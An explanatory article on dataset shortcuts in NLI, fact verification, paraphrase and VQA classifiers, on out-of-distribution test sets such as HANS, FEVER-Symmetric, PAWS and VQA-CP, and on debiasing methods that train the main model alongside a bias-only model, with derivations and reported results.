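# Debiasing neural classifiers with bias-only models, and testing them out of distribution

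## What is a dataset bias, and how is reliance on it tested?

A neural classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of labels. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs agree with the labels people have given to a large collection of examples, but it doesn't specify which properties of the input the network should use. If an incidental property accompanies a label throughout the training data, the network can learn that property instead of the intended one and still score well on test data with the same pattern. Researchers call such a property a dataset bias, or a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for the label and need not predict it elsewhere.

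One group of remedies uses a bias-only model. The designers train this deliberately limited model alongside the main model, which is the classifier meant for use. The bias-only model can predict the label only through the shortcut. Its predictions steer the main model towards other evidence, and the designers drop it before testing. "Bias" has a narrow meaning here. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, distinguish it in a footnote from the mishandling of gender or racial stereotypes, another common meaning of the word.

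Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2022. They used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, or networks of similar or smaller size, so their scores reflect the models of those years.

### Four tasks

Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference. The system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates why both sentences matter. A premise about two boys swimming in the pool entails the hypothesis that two children are swimming there, a premise about two women swimming there contradicts it, and a premise about two girls playing basketball is neutral. The two standard training sets are SNLI, with about 550,000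 pairs whose premises come from photo captions, and MNLI (also written MultiNLI), which adds genres such as fiction, letters and telephone speech.

A fact verification system judges a claim against a piece of evidence. The FEVER dataset draws its evidence from Wikipedia and has the labels "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". For instance, a line that calls Tim Roth an English actor supports the claim that he is one.

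Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" are paraphrases. Swapping the two places in the first phrase changes its meaning, even though the words are the same. The usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora.

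Visual question answering (VQA) pairs an image with a question such as "What color is the plate?". Systems usually treat it as classification over a thousand or more candidate answers.

### What training rewards

For each input the network's last layer produces one raw score per label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials,

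$$\hat p_j = \frac{\exp(r_j)}{\sum_i \exp(r_i)}.$$

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1, so the loss is largest when the network is confident and wrong. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

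A bias-only model can have the same design as the full classifier but receive only part of the input. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives a recent example, in which a pretrained language model receives only the hypothesis, and the softmax and the loss are unchanged.

The loss depends on the probability the model gives to the right label, regardless of how the model arrived at it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that when a shortcut gives the right label for most training examples, minimizing the loss does little to make the model learn the rule that would also cover the rest.

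### Labels without the premise

Between March and May 2018, three studies found that classifiers given only the hypothesis were about twice as accurate on SNLI as a rule that always picks the most common label, when they should have been no more accurate. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a standard network of the time on hypotheses alone. It labelled 69.00% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.28% for the most common label. On MNLI it reached about 55%, compared with 35%. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, obtained 67.0% on SNLI with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only words and two-word sequences. Tsuchiya reached 63.3% with a naive Bayes model, which treats each single word as independent evidence, so most of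 the signal is in individual words.

The words come from the way people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they fell into habits. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, a worker wrote a contradiction by negation (she is *not* taking money for her sticks) and a neutral sentence by adding a purpose (she sells them to provide for her family). Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody" and "no" mark contradictions across the dataset, while generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" mark entailments. The annotation guidelines included an example that rewrote two dogs in a field as animals outdoors, which probably primed the workers. Length also predicts the label, since neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short.

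This explanation fits SICK, a dataset with similar image descriptions whose sentences came from hand-written rules. Tsuchiya's model scored 56.7% on SICK, the same as always guessing the most common label. But the explanation does not cover every case. Poliak and colleagues found a hypothesis-only advantage in six of the ten datasets they tested, including one whose sentence pairs came from templates. On that dataset, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.57%, above the best published result for models given both sentences.

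Other tasks have the same weakness. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER claims without evidence and got 61.7%, where guessing gives 33.3%. In the training claims, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in claims labelled "refutes", because annotators often made false claims by negating true ones. To test whether the accuracy came from information about the world, the team trained a smaller claim-only network with pretrained word vectors and again with random ones, which contain no such information. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%. Evidence still improves accuracy considerably. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a claim-only model reaches 61.5% on FEVER and a model with both inputs reaches 88.9%. For visual question answering, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just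 Assume; Look and Answer*, report 43.0% on the VQA v2 dataset for a network that receives only the question, and 51.6% with the image as well.

A high score from partial input proves that the data contains a shortcut, but not that a network given the full input uses it. To test whether networks do, Tsuchiya trained two on complete SNLI pairs and replaced every word of the premise with a placeholder at test time. One network still correctly labelled 66.0% of the test pairs that naive Bayes had solved from the hypothesis, where chance is about 37%, but only 33.7% of the remaining pairs. This suggests that it was largely using the hypothesis alone to classify the pairs that naive Bayes had solved.

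### The shift between training and test

An in-distribution test takes held-out examples from the same source and the same collection procedure as the training data, so the shortcut works there too. An out-of-distribution test changes the relation between inputs and labels. Write $y$ for the label, $r$ for the features that are relevant to the task and $b$ for the biased features. The shift that matters here is

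$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid b) \neq P_{\text{test}}(y \mid b), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid r) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid r).$$

Between the training data and the out-of-distribution test data, the relationship between the biased features $b$ and the label changes, while the relationship between the relevant features $r$ and the label stays the same. A model therefore keeps its accuracy if it has learned $r$ but loses it if it has learned $b$. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) gives a similar definition in terms of the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and limits the differences to features irrelevant to the task.

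The equations don't specify which features belong under $b$. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), whether a feature is relevant depends on the task its designers intend. Waterbirds are often found near water in nature, so the correlation between bird and background is spurious only because the designers want the classifier to look at the bird. If they wanted to classify habitats, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the spurious feature. Other spurious correlations come from how the data were collected, as when a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of one class. The survey reserves the word "shortcut" for cases in which a model relies on a spurious correlation.

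*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) implements the two equations almost literally in a test with coloured images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but a random quarter of the labels are flipped, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every split. Each image is then coloured red or green so that colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set. A small network with standard training scored 87.4% in training but 17.1% at test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, while the same kind of network scored 73.0% on grey images.

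### How the main test sets came about

The most widely used image benchmark of this kind is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land; in the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. With standard training, a 50-layer image network reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted by their frequency in training, but 60.0% on the worst combination. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

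For natural language inference, the quickest way to make a test set is to filter an existing one. Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only classifier over the SNLI and MNLI test sets and kept the examples it got wrong as SNLI-hard, with about 3,200 pairs, and MNLI-hard. The strongest of the three networks they tested scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 72.7% on the hard part and 93.4% on the easy part. They warn that the hard examples still contain artefacts. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, where it becomes a new cue for those labels.

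HANS tests whether a model relies on a different shortcut, the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and found that 2,158 were labeled entailment and 261 were not. They then wrote templates that keep the overlap but vary the meaning. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", though the words are the same. HANS covers three versions of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis consists of words from the premise in any order, an unbroken stretch of the premise, or a complete grammatical unit of it, such as a clause. Each version has five templates for entailment and five for non-entailment, with 1,000 sentence pairs per template, for a total of 30,000 pairs. HANS merges the labels "neutral" and "contradiction" into non-entailment.

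All four networks that the team trained on MNLI, including BERT, almost always answered "entailment". Their accuracy was nearly perfect where that answer was correct and mostly below 10% where it was not; BERT scored 0% on pairs that exchange subject and object. Unfamiliar wording in the artificial template sentences probably does not explain the low scores, because the team used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, and the errors were all in the direction that the overlap shortcut predicts.

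To build FEVER-Symmetric, Schuster and colleagues took pairs of a claim and its evidence and, for each one, wrote a second pair by hand that has the same label but states a contrary fact. For example, one original pair says that Tim Roth is an English actor, and the new pair says that he is American. Both pairs are labelled "supports". Swapping the evidence between them gives two more pairs, which are labelled "refutes". This turned 239 original pairs into 956. Every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with each label, so no phrase in either one predicts the label. The set omits the label "not enough information". BERT scored 86.2% on the original development pairs with the other two labels and 58.3% on the newly written pairs. The test set has two versions, and scores on one are not comparable with scores on the other. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) reports both.

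PAWS tests whether paraphrase models rely on word overlap, as HANS does for inference models. In QQP, about 80% of the pairs that contain the same words in a different order are paraphrases, so word overlap predicts the label well. To build *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) automatically swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names, and used a language model to keep only fluent results. Five people then judged each pair. For a second portion, drawn from Wikipedia, they also translated sentences into German and back, which yields reordered sentences that mostly keep their meaning. In the Quora portion of PAWS, only 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases. BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on this portion, hardly more than a rule that always answers "paraphrase".

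Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP by re-splitting an existing VQA dataset, without adding new data. They pooled its training and validation questions, grouped them by question type (the opening words) and correct answer, and assigned each whole group to either training or test. For example, "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" may go to training, along with every other colour question whose answer is "white", while those with the answer "black" go to test. Most test answers are still familiar from training, since the thousand most common training answers cover more than 95% of them. A rule that gives the most common training answer for each question type scored 32.06% on VQA v2 and 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. The strongest network the team tested dropped from 59.71% to 36.33%.

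### Uninformative and misleading shortcuts

All these sets break a shortcut, some by making it useless and others by making it point to the wrong label. A rule that follows only the shortcut scores differently on the two kinds of set. Most of the scores below follow from how the sets were built, but Agrawal and colleagues measured the one for VQA-CP.

| Test set | Shortcut | Accuracy of following it | State of the shortcut at test |
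|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 50% | uninformative |
| FEVER-Symmetric | wording of the claim | 50% | uninformative |
| HANS, all pairs | word overlap | 50% | uninformative |
| HANS, non-entailed half | word overlap | 0% | misleading |
| SNLI-hard | wording of the hypothesis | 0% for the classifier that selected it | misleading |
| PAWS, Quora portion | word overlap | 31.3% | misleading for most pairs |
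| VQA-CP v2 | question type | 8.76% | misleading |
| Coloured digits | colour | 10% | misleading |

On a misleading test, a model can raise its score by doing the reverse of what the shortcut suggests. A classifier of coloured digits that always answered against the colour would score 90% without learning anything about digits, more than the 75% that the shape of the digit allows. This strategy doesn't help on a balanced set such as HANS, where a model that always answers "non-entailment" gets every pair right in one half and every pair wrong in the other. A score on the non-entailed half therefore means little without the score on the entailed half, and *Mind the Trade-off* likewise reports duplicates and non-duplicates in PAWS separately. VQA-CP is especially vulnerable to this strategy because the answer frequencies in its test set are roughly the inverse of those in training.

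When the shortcut is uninformative on a test set, following it still gives 50% accuracy, so a model that relies on it for many examples and on real evidence for the others can have a respectable average. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background as well as the mean. Reliance on the shortcut is clearest on bias-conflicting examples, where the shortcut points to a wrong label, and is hidden on bias-aligned examples, where it points to the right one.

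### The remedies in outline

Agrawal and colleagues proposed a new architecture for their own benchmark, with one module that recognises objects and attributes and another that works out the range of plausible answers. This design is of little use outside visual question answering. Model-agnostic methods change only the loss or the output probabilities, so they work with any main model and, given a suitable bias-only model, for any known shortcut. Ensemble methods combine the main model's predictions with those of the bias-only model during training, for example by multiplying their probabilities, or use the bias-only model to give less weight to the examples it already solves. Adversarial methods add an auxiliary classifier that tries to predict the label from the biased part of the input, and train the main network's internal representation to make that classifier fail.

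In either family, designers must choose a shortcut to work against, and they usually choose a test that targets the same shortcut. For example, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trains its bias-only model for FEVER on the claims alone and evaluates the main model on FEVER-Symmetric, where the claim alone does not help predict the label. A matched test set like this measures whether the main model has stopped using that cue, but not whether it now relies on the evidence or on another shortcut that still works on the test set.

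## How does training alongside a bias-only model work?

Ensemble methods combine the bias-only model's probabilities with the main model's to compute the loss. If the bias-only model already gives the correct label a high probability, the loss is low, and teaching the main model the same shortcut would hardly reduce it further. The loss falls much more when the main model correctly classifies the examples on which the shortcut fails.

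### The procedure

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the two models one after the other:

1. Fit the bias-only model to the training data with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, then freeze its weights.
2. For each training example, run both models and combine their probabilities into a single distribution.
3. Compute the loss on the combined distribution and use its gradient to update the main model only.
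4. After training, discard the bias-only model and classify with the main model alone.

Any kind of classifier can serve as the bias-only model. For VQA-CP, Clark and colleagues gave it only the question type, one of 65 categories such as "What color is". For word overlap in MNLI, they used a linear classifier with five features, including whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise and what share of its words do. They wanted this classifier only to tell entailment from the other two labels, so they made it split the remaining probability equally between neutral and contradiction. The main model and the bias-only model learn from the same training examples, so the bias-only model must not memorise them, or it would be confident about examples that the shortcut does not explain.

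He, Zha and Wang (2019) proposed the same scheme at about the same time in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, and called it DRiFt. DRiFt adds the frozen bias-only model's raw scores to the main model's before the softmax, so the main model only has to supply the residual, which is what the bias-only model's scores leave out. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, adding them amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The models converged slowly this way, so the team trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four, and its smaller networks for 80 instead of 30.

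*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* trains both models at once, which is more convenient in practice, but the two models may then share components. For example, the bias-only model can be a small classifier on top of the main model's sentence encoder (the part of the network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers). If the bias-only loss could update that encoder, training would make the encoder better at representing the shortcut. The method therefore blocks the gradient from the bias-only loss to every shared component, and the loss on the combined distribution trains the main model.

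When the two models were combined as a product, joint training and two-stage training reached similar accuracy on HANS, so the choice between them seems mostly practical. Two-stage training is easier to analyse because the bias-only model stays fixed while the main model learns. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore restrict their theory to two-stage training in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*.

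### Why multiply the probabilities?

Write $p_k$ for the main model's probability for label $k$ and $q_k$ for the bias-only model's. The product of experts combines them as

$$e_k = \frac{p_k\,q_k}{\sum_j p_j\,q_j}.$$

Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Let $r$ again stand for the features relevant to the task, $b$ for the biased features and $y$ for the label. The sign $\propto$ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label". Then

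$$P(y \mid r, b) \;\propto\; P(y \mid r)\,P(b \mid y, r) \;=\; P(y \mid r)\,P(b \mid y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid r)\,\frac{P(y \mid b)}{P(y)}.$$

The first and last steps follow from Bayes' rule. The middle step assumes that the biased features and the relevant features are independent given the label. For SNLI, this would mean that, among contradictions, the word "nobody" is equally likely to appear in the hypothesis whatever the rest of the pair contains.

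Ordinary training fits the probability of the label given the whole input. In the ensemble, the bias-only model supplies $P(y \mid b)$. For the combined distribution to match the training data, the main model must supply the remaining factor, $P(y \mid r)$, which should still hold out of distribution. The main model still receives the whole input because designers can rarely remove the shortcut from it. In SNLI, for example, the words that reveal the label are also part of the hypothesis's meaning.

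Clark and colleagues leave out of the product the division by $P(y)$, the overall frequency of each label. They note that the three labels are equally common in MNLI, so dividing would make no difference there. In visual question answering, they want the main model to lose its preference for frequent answers anyway.

Rearranged, the same result gives the main model that minimises the loss. Xiong and colleagues write it as

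$$p_k^{*} \;\propto\; \frac{P(y = k \mid x)}{q_k},$$

where $x$ is the whole input. Training in effect divides the bias-only prediction out of the full prediction. In a task with two equally common labels, this changes the predicted label exactly when the bias-only model gives that label a higher probability than the full input does. Suppose that the full input makes "paraphrase" 80% likely and word overlap alone makes it 90% likely. The division gives $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.89$ for "paraphrase" and $0.2/0.1 = 2$ for "not a paraphrase", or 31% and 69% after rescaling. This is sensible if the bias-only model is right, because then the rest of the input must have counted against "paraphrase". It still costs accuracy on an in-distribution test, where "paraphrase" is the better guess.

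The division can also remove too much. If the bias-only model is overconfident, its error passes into the main model. If its input contains relevant information, the main model loses that information. He and colleagues saw the second problem with a bias-only model that received all the words of both sentences but not their order, which still captures much of what the sentences mean. When they used it to debias a network that also ignores word order, the network's accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set dropped from 85.3% to 62.6%. With a bias-only model that received only the hypothesis, accuracy dropped only to 83.9%.

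### What reaches the main model

The gradient shows how the product acts on single examples. Let $z_k$ be the main model's raw score for label $k$. Multiplying by $q_k$ is the same as adding $\log q_k$ to that score before the softmax, so the loss for an example with correct label $y$ is

$$L = -\log e_y = -(z_y + \log q_y) + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j + \log q_j).$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_k$ gives

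$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = e_k - \delta_{yk},$$

where $\delta_{yk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, a pattern known as a one-hot label. Plain training has the same formula with $p_k$ in place of $e_k$. The update therefore depends on how far the combined distribution is from the correct answer, not on how far the main model is from it.

Suppose a main model at the start of training gives each of the three inference labels a probability of one third. The hypothesis contains "nobody", and the bias-only model gives 0.05 to entailment, 0.05 to neutral and 0.90 to contradiction. Because the main model's probabilities are equal, the combined distribution is the same as the bias-only model's. The gradient on the correct label's score has size 0.10 if that label is contradiction and 0.95 if it is entailment. In plain training, it has size 0.67 in both cases.

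Training with the product also changes the gradients on the other labels. When entailment is correct, plain training pushes the neutral and contradiction scores down equally, by 0.33 each. The product pushes neutral down by 0.05 and contradiction, the label that the shortcut wrongly suggests, down by 0.90.

These pushes cancel out if the bias-only model is accurate. In that case, 90 of every 100 hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, and each raises the contradiction score by 0.10. The other ten each lower it by 0.90. The total is 9 in each direction, so the main model learns nothing about the label from the word. In plain training, the 90 contradictions each raise the score by 0.67 and the ten exceptions each lower it by only 0.33, so the main model soon associates "nobody" with contradiction.

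An example's gradient is zero when the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it equals the gradient without the bias-only model when that model gives every label the same probability. An example still contributes a good deal even when the bias-only model picks the right label, if it does so with a probability of only 0.5.

He and colleagues read the same mathematics as a penalty. The logarithm of the combined probability of the correct label is

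$$\log e_y = \log p_y + \log q_y - \log \sum_j p_j\,q_j.$$

Training maximises this quantity. The first term is the ordinary objective, and the second is constant because the bias-only model is frozen. The sum in the last term is large when both models put most of their probability on the same label, so this term discourages the main model from agreeing with the bias-only model. Only the first term rewards the main model for agreeing when the label is correct.

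### Weighting the examples instead

A simpler remedy leaves the main model's predictions alone and changes how much each example counts. Clark and colleagues use this as a baseline, with a weight of one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label:

$$L = -(1 - q_y)\,\log p_y.$$

In the example with "nobody", the weight is 0.10 if contradiction is correct and 0.95 if entailment is. Liu and colleagues also divide by the sum of the weights in each batch (the group of examples used for one update), so that a batch full of easy examples doesn't produce a tiny update.

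*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* generalises the weight by adding an exponent $\gamma$ and calls the result the debiased focal loss:

$$L = -(1 - q_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y.$$

The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign; minimising it as printed would train the model to avoid the correct label. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives plain training, and $\gamma = 1$ gives Clark and colleagues' baseline. The default is $\gamma = 2$, which gives weights of 0.01 and 0.90 in the example. The name comes from the focal loss used in object detection, which gives less weight to examples that the classifier being trained already handles well. The debiased version instead gives less weight to examples that the bias-only model handles well.

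Another option, which Xiong and colleagues include in their theory, is to weight each example's loss by $1/q_y$, the inverse of the bias-only probability. They show that this gives the same optimal main model as the product of experts. The weights $1 - q_y$ and $(1 - q_y)^2$ do not always do so, as the "nobody" example shows. Suppose again that 90% of these hypotheses are contradictions and 5% each are entailed and neutral, and that nothing else in the pair helps to predict the label. An unbiased main model should then give contradiction a probability of one third. The last column of the table gives the probability of contradiction that minimises each loss.

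| Method | Gradient on the correct label's score, contradiction correct | The same, entailment correct | Probability of contradiction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Product of experts | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Weight $1/q_y$ | 0.74 | 13.3 | 0.33 |
| Weight $1-q_y$ | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The simple weight leaves some of the bias in place. The focal loss with its default exponent overcorrects, and the main model learns that "nobody" is evidence against contradiction. With only two labels, the simple weight would remove the bias exactly, because multiplying the frequencies $q$ and $1-q$ by $1-q$ and $q$ respectively makes them equal. With the exact weight, a single exception counts 18 times as much as a typical example, so a few mislabelled pairs could dominate an update.

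The crudest form of weighting is to delete the examples that the bias-only model solves. The remaining examples all contradict the shortcut, which creates a new shortcut in the opposite direction. When He and colleagues tried this with a hypothesis-only model, BERT's accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set fell from 90.8% to 71.2%.

Method names in this literature are not always reliable. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, a paper from 2026, reweights examples instead of multiplying probabilities. Each example's weight is roughly $1/c^{1.5}$, where $c$ is the bias-only model's highest probability for any label, right or wrong. In the "nobody" example, the weight before normalisation is about 1.17 whether the pair is a contradiction or an entailment. A pair on which the bias-only model is uniform gets a weight of about 5.2. The scheme therefore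 gives low weight to examples the bias-only model confidently gets wrong, as well as those it confidently gets right, even though the mistakes are the examples that expose the shortcut.

### RUBi's mask

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, developed another combination for visual question answering. A question-only branch produces one number per answer, and a sigmoid function squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is a mask $m$, which multiplies the main model's raw scores before the softmax:

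$$e = \operatorname{softmax}(z \odot m), \qquad m = \sigma(s),$$

where $s$ is the output of the question-only branch, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ means multiplication answer by answer. For the question "What color is the banana?", the branch learns a mask value of 0.8 for "yellow" and lower values for other colours. In the team's illustration, the probability of "yellow" rises from 0.80 to 0.94 when the banana is yellow, and the loss drops from 0.22 to 0.06. When the banana is green, the mask again favours "yellow", and the loss on the correct answer rises from 0.69 to 1.20.

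RUBi trains all its parts jointly on the sum of two losses. The main loss is computed on the masked predictions and updates the main model, the question encoder and the network that produces the mask. Another classifier on top of that network predicts the answer from the question alone, and its loss keeps the bias-only branch learning the shortcut. As in the joint training described above, this question-only loss does not update the encoder that both models share. Unlike in that method, the main loss also trains part of the bias-only branch.

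The Bayesian argument does not apply to this combination, because RUBi multiplies raw scores rather than probabilities. A mask value of 0.2 lowers a score of 2 to 0.4, making that answer less likely, but raises a score of −2 to −0.4, making that answer more likely. Whether the mask favours or penalises an answer therefore depends partly on the main model's scores.

### Letting the main model choose how far to trust the bias

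The product of experts treats the bias-only model as equally reliable on every example, apart from the confidence that the model itself reports. Clark and colleagues relax this with a method they call learned-mixin, which adds a gate $g(x)$:

$$e = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(\log p + g(x)\,\log q\bigr), \qquad g(x) = \log\bigl(1 + \exp(w \cdot h)\bigr).$$

Here $h$ is the main model's last hidden layer, a list of numbers that represents the input just before classification, and $w$ is a list of weights learned along with the model's other weights. The outer function keeps the gate positive, so the ensemble cannot reverse the bias-only prediction. A gate of 1 gives the ordinary product, and a gate of 0 switches the bias-only model off.

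On VQA-CP, the gate's value increased with the expected accuracy of the bias-only answer, as intended (rank correlation 0.77). For example, the usual training answer to questions that begin with "How many" is "2". The gate was 5.61 for a picture where "2" was correct and 0.17 for one with 17 birds.

Nothing in the loss obliges the gate to do this, however. A main model free of the shortcut with a gate of 1 can produce the same combined distribution as a main model full of the shortcut with a gate of 0. The loss is then identical, and only the first of these main models is useful once the bias-only model is gone. Xiong and colleagues accordingly exclude learned-mixin from their guarantee. Clark and colleagues found that the gate did sometimes collapse towards zero, and they added a penalty to prevent it:

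$$R = \lambda\,H\bigl(\operatorname{softmax}(g(x)\,\log q)\bigr), \qquad H(v) = -\sum_k v_k \log v_k.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is largest for a uniform distribution, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Clark and colleagues label this version "+H". With bias-only probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, the entropy is 1.10 for a gate of 0, 0.39 for a gate of 1 and 0.04 for a gate of 2. The penalty therefore falls as the gate grows, even past 1, the value given by the Bayesian derivation. On a reading comprehension test with distracting sentences added to the passages, the average gate was 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it. Clark and colleagues attribute the high value to a very weak bias-only model, whose predictions the ensemble can scale up without much harm.

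The penalty's strength also needs tuning. The best value ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across their experiments. They had no suitable development set, so they chose the value by the score on the out-of-distribution test set. They call this an important caveat, and it applies to all "+H" results below.

### Tests with an artificial shortcut

In real data nobody knows exactly what the shortcut is or how strongly it predicts the label, so Clark and colleagues planted their own shortcuts in MNLI. They added a token ("0", "1" or "2", one for each label) to the start of each hypothesis and gave the bias-only model only this token. The main model was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. For the out-of-distribution test, they chose the token at random.

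They built three versions:

- In Indicator, the token matches the correct label 80% of the time.
- In Excluder, it matches only 3% of the time, so it mostly rules a label out.
- In Dependent, a second marker at the end of the hypothesis reveals whether the first token is reliable. In 80% of the pairs the end marker is "0" and the first token matches the label with a probability of 90%. In the other 20% the end marker is "1" and the first token is random. The bias-only model doesn't receive the end marker.

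Each cell below gives accuracy on the out-of-distribution test, then on the in-distribution test, where the planted shortcut still works. The last row shows a network trained with random tokens, which serves as an upper limit for the out-of-distribution score.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
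| Product of experts | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Random tokens in training | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

A network that ignored the token would score about the same on both tests, so the gap between the two scores measures how much a network still relies on the shortcut. On Indicator, all the methods recover most of the lost accuracy. The gap shrinks from 17 points with plain training to 5 with the product and to less than 1 with the penalised gate.

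On Excluder, reweighting gains only about 2 points, while the product gains about 9. The bias-only model gives about 3% to the label that the token names and about 48.5% to each of the other two. The correct label is one of those two for nearly every training example, so these examples all get a weight of about 0.5, and reweighting hardly differs from plain training. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few examples free of the bias to emphasise. The product doesn't have this problem because it works on individual labels, dividing out the low probability of the excluded label on every example.

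Dependent breaks the independence assumption because the end marker carries information about the first token even when the label is fixed. As a result, the product over-corrects. When the end marker is "1", the first token is random, so an unbiased network should give an average probability of 33% to the label that the first token indicates. The network trained with the product gave it 22.5%.

The division formula explains the direction of the error. The bias-only model can't distinguish the reliable tokens from the random ones, so it gives the named label a probability of about 79% in both cases. The main model also receives the end marker, and during training it can learn that this probability is too high whenever the marker is "1". It can correct the combined distribution only by lowering its own probability for the named label. For a pair with no other evidence, full compensation would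 bring that probability down to about 6%. This correction remains after the bias-only model is removed, so the main model is biased against the label that the token names.

Learned-mixin handles these pairs differently, using a gate that fell to 0.00 when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The network gave the named label 34.5%, close to the unbiased value. The gate can reasonably exceed 1 here because the first token is right 90% of the time when the end marker is "0", compared with the bias-only model's average of 79%.

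Real shortcuts probably resemble Dependent more than Indicator. The word "not" predicts contradiction more strongly in some kinds of sentence than in others, and a main model that reads both sentences can distinguish these kinds better than a model with a handful of features. But the gate's advantage in these tests depends on a single marker that shows directly whether the shortcut applies.

He et al. varied the strength of a planted shortcut. They put a label's name and the word "and" in front of each SNLI hypothesis. In training, the name was correct at a chosen rate and random otherwise, and in the test it was always random. Their bias-only model was a BERT classifier that received the entire hypothesis, to imitate designers who suspect the hypothesis but don't know which word is at fault. At a rate of 90%, plain training lost about 20 points of accuracy compared with data without the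 planted word. Models trained with DRiFt lost about 5 points at most. They started from a lower accuracy, though, because the hypothesis-only model also captured ordinary information that the main model then failed to learn fully.

They compared this with an ideal bias-only model that receives only the planted word. Training with it amounts to deleting the examples whose label the word reveals and training normally on the rest. This beat plain training at every rate that left some examples to train on, though accuracy still fell at high rates because few examples remained. At a rate of 100%, no method does better than guessing. The bias-only model then always predicts the correct label with certainty, so the main model receives no gradient, and only new data could separate the shortcut from the task.

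### Keeping the biased examples

All the methods above weaken the training signal from examples the shortcut solves. This shrinks the effective training set, and those examples may contain useful evidence besides the shortcut. Clark and colleagues write that an ideal method would make the main model solve these examples without the shortcut, and suspect this would require controlling how the network solves each one.

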